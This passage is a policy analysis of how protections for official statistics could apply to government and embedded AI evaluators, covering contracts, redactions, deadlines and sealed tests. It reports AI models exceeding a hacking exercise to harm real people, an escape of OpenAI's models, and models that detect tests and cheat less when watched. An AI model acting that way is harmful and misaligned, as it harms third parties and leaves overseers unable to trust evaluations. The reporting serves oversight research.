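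Under the memo's proposals, NIST would also publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get new models early. Public criteria would make it harder for officials to reward a friendly company with early access, and they would reveal nothing about how to attack a computer system.

### Evaluators inside the developers' offices

Some private evaluators have approached developers directly. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators should work inside the company instead of testing only the finished model. A model can do damage while staff use it internally, long before release. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider with access only to the model can't see. Apollo sells such work, so it has an interest in the argument, but it has a good example in the attack on the company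 Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems, where the problem arose well before the final version that evaluators normally test.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised a team of outside evaluators "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started work. Its six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto the team's conclusions.

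The absence of a veto was new. A few days later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published a METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that they had carried out under the old terms, which let Anthropic block the review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing. However, the first report under the new terms, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), omitted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had removed that evidence, saying that it could help other developers move faster.

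The evaluators had more text redacted under the contract that protected them better, probably because the later team had seen many more of the company's secrets, while the earlier team had read only one internal report. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of independence. It matters more that METR could tell readers about the cuts, describe the missing evidence in general terms and list which important evidence it could not discuss.

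METR also used its freedom to disagree. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic admitted in the private version that the true figure might be above 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. Both versions can be defended, but the public one would have left readers more reassured, and they would not have known this without an outsider who had read both.

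OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors in November: Apollo, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Two of the contracts compare with Anthropic's as follows:

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI and Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|
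| Scale | Six people | Six weeks | Six people for four months |
| What the developer can have removed | Non-public information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the evaluator can say about it | That it happened, and whether findings depended on it | Whether it affected the conclusions | How it affected the conclusions |

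Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. An uncut version of the report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes.

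Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish any results about it. This restriction undermines much of the purpose of embedding evaluators, since Apollo argued for embedding on the grounds that some of the worst risks arise before release. The contract also leaves Transluce with a reason to soften its criticism, because it hopes for a larger assessment in early 2027 and the two sides have not yet settled the details.

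Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports a different restriction on Apollo, which can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain its own limits essential to the agreement.

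### What the critics say about the contracts

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself says that its access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes, correctly on the published terms, that it falls short of Altman's promise.

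*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a building that also houses some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties could not audit a client, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. He wrote this before Anthropic announced the terms, and METR's public disagreement in November is some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly to criticise. His second objection still stands, because METR has only a contract. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, whose authority comes from the law, and European Union law similarly gives officials the power to demand access to AI models.

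*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a problem that better contracts would not solve. An auditor can verify a company's accounts because accountants agree on how to measure profit. Nobody has settled how to measure the risk that people lose control of an AI system, so an evaluator who has seen secret evidence is offering a judgment, and other researchers can't improve on it without the evidence. METR's redacted report supports this, since much of what Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic says that some information would help criminals or competitors. The argument about criminals is strong, but the one about competitors is weaker because it would justify hiding almost anything a company had learned about its own models.

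### How the contracts compare with early access to statistics

Under these contracts, ministers have no say in what METR or Transluce publishes, but the developer has much more control than a British minister with early access to a statistic. The minister may not use that access to change the statistic's content or timing. The developer sees the report of its own test before publication, can have evidence removed and, in OpenAI's case, can ask for a delay. A bad report could also lose the developer customers, while a bad figure usually only embarrasses the minister.

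Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is a reasonable request, and a fixed time limit, after which the evaluator is free to publish, would keep the delay from becoming indefinite.

METR, Transluce and Apollo can tell readers when a developer's cuts have affected their conclusions. In this respect their contracts are better than the rules for statistics, under which an official can persuade a statistician to soften a sentence without leaving a trace in the published release. Government evaluators could adopt the same disclosure term without a new law. AISI's 2024 account of its methods does not mention one, so the public now knows more about what OpenAI can remove from Transluce's report than about what it can remove from AISI's.

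## Which statistical protections would work for AI testing

In each of the eight cases, five from official statistics and three from AI testing, a government broke a protection or had never put it in place.

| Case | Protection broken or missing | What followed | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| British statistics | No strict limit on early access | Currency prices moved before some releases until 2017 | The UK Statistics Authority, then economists |
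| US jobs figures | No legal limit on dismissing the commissioner | The President dismissed her, but nobody has found altered figures | The press, within hours |
| Argentine inflation | Statisticians lost control of staff and methods | The official rate was about 10 points too low for years | Dismissed staff, private economists, households |
| Greek deficit | No honest accounts before 2010, and no legal shield for the man who corrected them | Accurate figures, then 15 years of legal trouble | Eurostat |
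| Indian jobs survey | No fixed release date | The ministry held an approved report until after an election | Two commission members, then a newspaper |
| US AI testing centre | No right to publish | No reports on American models | A newspaper with unnamed sources |
| US tests of Chinese models | No rule on which models to report | Mostly fair scores, but a one-sided set of reports | Only readers who list all the reports can see it |
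| Britain's AISI | No statute, release dates or regulator | No known interference | Nobody has had cause to |

Outsiders caught most of the statistical failures because they could compare the official account with other evidence, such as shop prices in Argentina or an approved report in India. The reported instruction to the American testing centre became public only because people talked to a journalist. The most valuable rules for AI testing are therefore those that would let outsiders see a breach.

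### A deadline that starts with a model's release

A release calendar doesn't work for tests of new models, because even four weeks' notice could reveal a launch that the developer is keeping secret. A deadline counted from the launch would give most of the same protection. The evaluation body would promise, in a published rule, to report on every model it tests within a fixed number of days after the model's public launch, wherever the developer is based. Regular publications, such as AISI's trends report, could still follow a release calendar.

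In the illustrative timetable below, the limit is 28 days and the developer gives access five weeks before launch. The stage lengths are roughly those the AI Security Institute gave in its 2024 account.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer gives access. The evaluators settle their test plan and publish a digital fingerprint of it |
| 14 | They finish the automated tests and decide whether to go further |
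| 28 | They finish the hands-on tests and give first findings to the developer and to officials who need them |
| 35 | The developer launches the model. The evaluators announce that they have tested it, when they got access and when the report is due |
| 49 | They finish the deepest tests and send the developer a draft |
| 56 | The developer's time for comments ends |
| 63 | The evaluators publish the report, or a notice that they are withholding it |
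| 153 | If they withheld it, they publish it now or issue a new notice with reasons |

The fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from the plan's file. Changing one word of the plan would produce a different code. Once the plan is public, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the evaluators wrote the plan before they saw the results. Until then, the code doesn't reveal the model or the tests. A fingerprint would have let readers check the American centre's assurance about its DeepSeek V4 benchmarks.

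Outsiders could also count the fingerprints. If an evaluation body published twelve fingerprints in a year but only nine reports or notices followed, three tests would be unaccounted for.

A 28-day limit looks realistic. The American centre published its assessment 31 days after GLM-5.2 was released, so it would have had to publish three days earlier or explain the delay. AISI has published some results much sooner.

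The developer's choices could weaken the timetable in two ways. It might give the evaluators access only two days before launch, leaving them 30 days for all their work. The launch-day announcement would include the date of access, so readers could see why the report was thin. The developer might also use the model only inside the company and never launch it, in which case the timetable would never start. To cover this, the evaluators could publish a notice 180 days after getting access, whether or not the model had launched, and leave out its name if it was still secret.

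A notice of withholding would name the model and the official who decided to withhold the result, give the date of the next review, and state the reason in general terms. As in the Indian example, a missing result means more when readers know when to expect it. But attackers who read "unrepaired security flaw" would learn that there is something to find, so for the first 90 days the evaluators could give only "safety or security" as the reason. Officials could also use that vague phrase to hide an embarrassing result, so someone outside the government would have to see the full report.

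### Sealed questions and open methods

Statistical agencies can safely publish their questionnaires, because reading a labour survey doesn't change whether someone has a job. But AI evaluators can't publish their questions while a test is in use, because developers could train on them.

The chemistry test DualChem, which the company Scale built with CAISSI, gives an idea of the size of the problem. It has 600 questions, and FedScoop reported that models generally got about 50 per cent of the dual-use questions right, while the best got about 67 per cent. Suppose 200 of the questions leaked, and an average model learned the answers to all of them but still got half of the rest right:

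score = (200 + 0.50 × 400) ÷ 600 = 67 per cent

The average model would now look as good as the best one. Scale kept the questions out of circulation for this reason.

NIST launched a wider version of this approach, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. The platform belongs to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, not to CAISSI. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists August 2026 as the start of testing. An organisation with a useful dataset gives it to NIST with a task. Developers submit their models, and NIST runs them on data the developers never see.

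The first three tests are on controlling quantum dots (tiny structures that hold single electrons), with 641 trials; checking variations in human genes, with 10,000; and recognising emergencies in images, with 3,000. NIST's *AITE Overview* links to a published plan for each test, so outsiders can study the method without seeing the questions.

In the same source, NIST also promises to post results for every system submitted, name the organisation that submitted it, and publish a summary report at least once a year. In its road map, NIST (2026) adds that it will test models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows, and print a measure of uncertainty beside each score. These are good statistical practices. An evaluation body that posts everything can't report only the failures of one country's models, and testing in order of arrival makes it harder to favour one company. But the road map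 refers to results for each "eligible model" without defining "eligible", which leaves room for exclusions.

The platform has faced little pressure so far. It began with results from a single model, and ministers are unlikely to care which model is best at tasks involving quantum dots. Taking part is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor score can stay away. NIST says in its *FAQs* that it will protect data and models as "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret, so classified questions about weapons would need another system. It also warns that results from so few tasks may not apply to new ones.

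A sealed test needs two other safeguards that the road map doesn't mention. One is to publish old questions. An evaluation body with 600 questions could retire 200 each year, publish them with the models' answers, and add 200 new ones. It could use the 400 it kept to compare one year with the next, and after three years the whole original set would be public. Statisticians do something similar when they replace an old inflation basket and link the new index to the old one.

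The other protection is an outside audit. Suppose a tester under pressure changed the marks on 30 of a model's 600 answers, which would move its score by five percentage points. An auditor who re-marked 60 answers chosen at random would have only about a 4 per cent chance of missing all 30. Auditors would also need the testing records to see whether the testers had stopped trying too early. Questions about weapons would stay secret even after they are retired, and only auditors with security clearance could see them.

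### Early access, revisions, tenure and political comment

| Protection | Does it carry over? | Rule for an AI evaluation body |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on early access | With changes | Officials who must act on a finding can see it at any time. Others wait until 24 hours before publication. The published report lists everyone who saw it early, by job title and date |
| Revisions policy | Almost unchanged | The old score stays beside the new one, with the date and reason for the change |
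| Secure tenure | Unchanged, but it needs a law | The director has a fixed term, and the government can dismiss the director only on listed grounds |
| Separation from political comment | Unchanged | Ministers comment in their own statements, at least 30 minutes after the release |

The early access rule has to be looser for AI testing than for statistics because AISI and CAISI exist partly to warn governments. It therefore relies more on records than on time limits. CAISI's staff could brief the White House as early as they liked, but the briefings would appear on the list. Recipients could ask for factual errors to be corrected, but only in writing, and the evaluators would publish these requests with the report. This would address the quiet pressure on wording that worried the UK Statistics Authority.

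When evaluators revise a score, they need to distinguish corrections from retests. A correction is needed when a faulty setup spoiled the test and made the old score wrong. If engineers instead retested the model with better tools, both scores are right, and readers need to know how much effort went into each. The American centre could have explained its two scores for GLM-5.2 with one sentence about the setup.

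Tenure is harder to protect in the United States, where recent Supreme Court decisions may let presidents dismiss the heads of independent agencies. A second-best rule would let a senior career official sign and release reports whenever the director's post is empty, so dismissing the director would not stop a report. The Bureau of Labor Statistics kept publishing unwelcome figures under its deputy commissioner while its commissioner's post was empty. The director should not also have a job advising ministers on AI policy, and staff who come from a developer should stay out of tests of its models for a fixed period after joining. AI testing bodies could adopt the separate budget request from official statistics unchanged.

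The rule on political comment is the easiest to adopt, and NIST already follows part of it by leaving ministers' remarks out of its recent evaluations. But its own staff sometimes mix political comment with technical work. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST announced technical practices that bodies from nine countries and the European Union had agreed on, and added that the American centre took part to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A reader in Kenya or Singapore, both members of the network, might reasonably wonder whether the centre's test scores serve the same aims.

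The centre's job includes promoting American AI as well as testing AI, so a waiting period before ministers can comment wouldn't separate the two roles. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed its areas of focus, including helping AI spread through the American economy and shaping "the international environment to support the adoption of U.S. AI". The Department of Commerce could move the promotional work to another office and leave the centre to do only testing.

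### Dangerous findings and an outside reviewer

Statistical rules offer little help with results that could teach someone to build a weapon. The evaluation body could write a full report for people with security clearance and a summary for the public. The summary would give the score, a comparison with earlier models and with people using ordinary tools, and whether the developer had fixed the problem. It would leave out the questions, the prompts and the method of attack.

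An outside reviewer with clearance would read both versions before publication and answer three questions in public:

- Does the summary give a fair impression of the full report?
- Would every omitted passage help someone cause harm?
- Did anyone ask for changes for other reasons?

Suppose the full report finds that a model gave correct help with 15 of 20 steps in making a toxic chemical, compared with 5 for the previous model, and the summary calls this "some improvement". The reviewer could tell the public that the summary understated the change, but couldn't describe the steps. If the evaluators decided to publish nothing, the reviewer would answer the last two questions about the notice of withholding.

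Reviewers would need protection too, since a government that disliked their answers could withdraw their clearance. A parliamentary committee or a national academy of sciences could appoint at least two of them, and the government could be required to announce any withdrawal of clearance.

Readers would still rely on somebody's judgment about evidence they can't see, which was Cotra's objection to private auditors. But judging whether a summary matches a report is much easier than judging whether a model is safe. The reviewer could also watch for cuts that protect only a developer's commercial secrets. If the evaluators accept such a cut, they could tell readers whether it affected the findings, on the same terms METR obtained from Anthropic.

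### The power to demand a model

Statistical agencies can often compel people and firms to answer, but AISI and CAISSI need a developer's consent to test an unreleased model.

The European Union can now compel developers to give it access to general-purpose AI models for testing. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. Under *Article 92*, the Office can test a model to check whether the developer is obeying the law if the documents it has obtained are not enough. It can also test a model to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU, particularly after an alert from its panel of scientists. The Office can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to run the tests. Each demand must include reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing.

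Those fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion would therefore risk a fine of up to €600 million. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that the powers cover any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and that refusing to provide information can itself bring a fine. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks the EU's powers among "the most far-reaching regulatory powers" that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

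The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risks, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, adds that the Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The Office will need the help, since its evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

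The European power also applies later, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer is using for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The Office therefore probably can't demand access to a model that is still in development, although a developer that refuses access after release risks a fine. AISI often sees a model weeks before launch, but only because the developer agrees to it, and the developer can withdraw that access.

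The power to demand access to a model doesn't make the AI Office independent. The Act treats the Office as a function of the Commission, a political body that also handles the EU's trade relations with the United States. Article 92 doesn't require the Office to publish test results. If the Commission wanted to avoid a dispute with the United States, it could find a serious flaw in an American model and settle the matter privately.

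Developers also have more reason to be guarded with the Office than firms have with a statistical agency, because the Office can fine them for what it finds. A government could reduce this problem by giving its evaluation body the power to demand any model already on sale, requiring that body to publish the results, and leaving fines to a separate regulator. Developers would still have some reason to be guarded, because they could lose customers over a bad report. Tests before release would still depend on voluntary agreements.

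### Crash tests and accident investigations as models

Critics of American AI policy often look to other kinds of safety work. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News compares AI testing with the work of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national safety standards.

Crash testing is a better precedent for AI testing than official statistics in one respect, because it names products and compares them. An evaluation body could run the same tests on every major AI model already on sale and publish the results side by side, which would give American and Chinese models equal attention.

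The comparison with crash testing is weaker for unfamiliar dangers. A carmaker that strengthens a car to pass a published crash test usually makes it safer on the road, but a developer that trains a model on published test questions may improve only its score. Engineers also understand fairly well what a collision does to a body. AI testing is less mature, so a government that set pass marks now could give buyers false confidence. Crash testing doesn't protect against political interference either, because the American agency that does it is part of a government department.

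Accident investigation is more useful after something has gone wrong, as it did during one of AISI's tests in July 2026. The institute had given Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, with internet access and the model's cyber safeguards turned off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI published a report on the incident on 4 August and no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

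Anthropic and AISI each published a fuller inquiry on 23 October. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in simulations for AISI and found that the model often decided, for bad reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results.

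A test score could not have explained the incident this well. But AISI had set up the test and Anthropic had built the model, so both were investigating their own work. Aviation avoids this by using separate investigators, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board, which neither runs airlines nor regulates them. A similar board for AI would also have had reason to investigate the escape of OpenAI's models that same month. It would need a legal right to the records. It could not replace testing, because it would start work only after an accident.

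A government could use all three approaches because they serve different purposes. Crash testing is a good model for comparing products on the market, and accident investigation is a good model for finding out why something failed. The statistical rules are meant to stop a minister from suppressing a report, which the other two approaches don't show how to do.

### Models that suspect a test

Independence can't make an AI model behave normally in a test, just as it did not persuade people to answer the ONS's jobs survey. AISI warned on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reported that in 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’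 safety tests* (2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American ones within a few months.

The model could consider the possibility and carry on as usual, so the 96 per cent doesn't mean that it behaved differently in all those runs. How suspicion changes behaviour matters more, and the evidence on that is mixed.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work, on long tasks where the model met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially. A false explanation of the purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one. A model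 that guesses wrongly about a test's purpose may therefore look more dangerous than it is.

By contrast, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated 34 per cent of the time on a task that tempted it to cheat. The rate fell to 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line explaining that the task measured behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. The result is tentative because the experiment took a couple of days and this comparison used only one task.

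If it holds more widely, test scores could be badly misleading. Suppose a model cheats 7 per cent of the time when it believes it is in a test and 34 per cent of the time otherwise. Suppose also that it believes this in 96 per cent of test runs, but in only 10 per cent of real work:

- cheating in tests: 0.96 × 7 + 0.04 × 34 = 8.1 per cent
- cheating in real work: 0.10 × 7 + 0.90 × 34 = 31.3 per cent

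The real rate would be almost four times the measured one. This is only an illustration, since the numbers come from different tests and the 10 per cent is invented. An honest evaluator and one under a minister's control would both report 8 per cent.

Suspicion that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse, as when Mythos 5 attacked real people after concluding that they were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to believe nothing is real. This is sensible because a model can make the same mistake in deployment.

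Evaluators could at least publish how often a model suspected a test and how its behaviour changed when it did. Developers don't always do this. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43 per cent of its audit records, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. But cheema found almost nothing in the company's report on whether that awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

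Statisticians have long checked unreliable responses against records created for other reasons, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics does with its jobs survey. AI evaluators can similarly compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, who work for OpenAI and could use its data. A government evaluator, which would also have to protect the privacy of the people in such records, would have to get them from the developer. For this problem, a legal right to data would therefore help more than secure tenure for the director.
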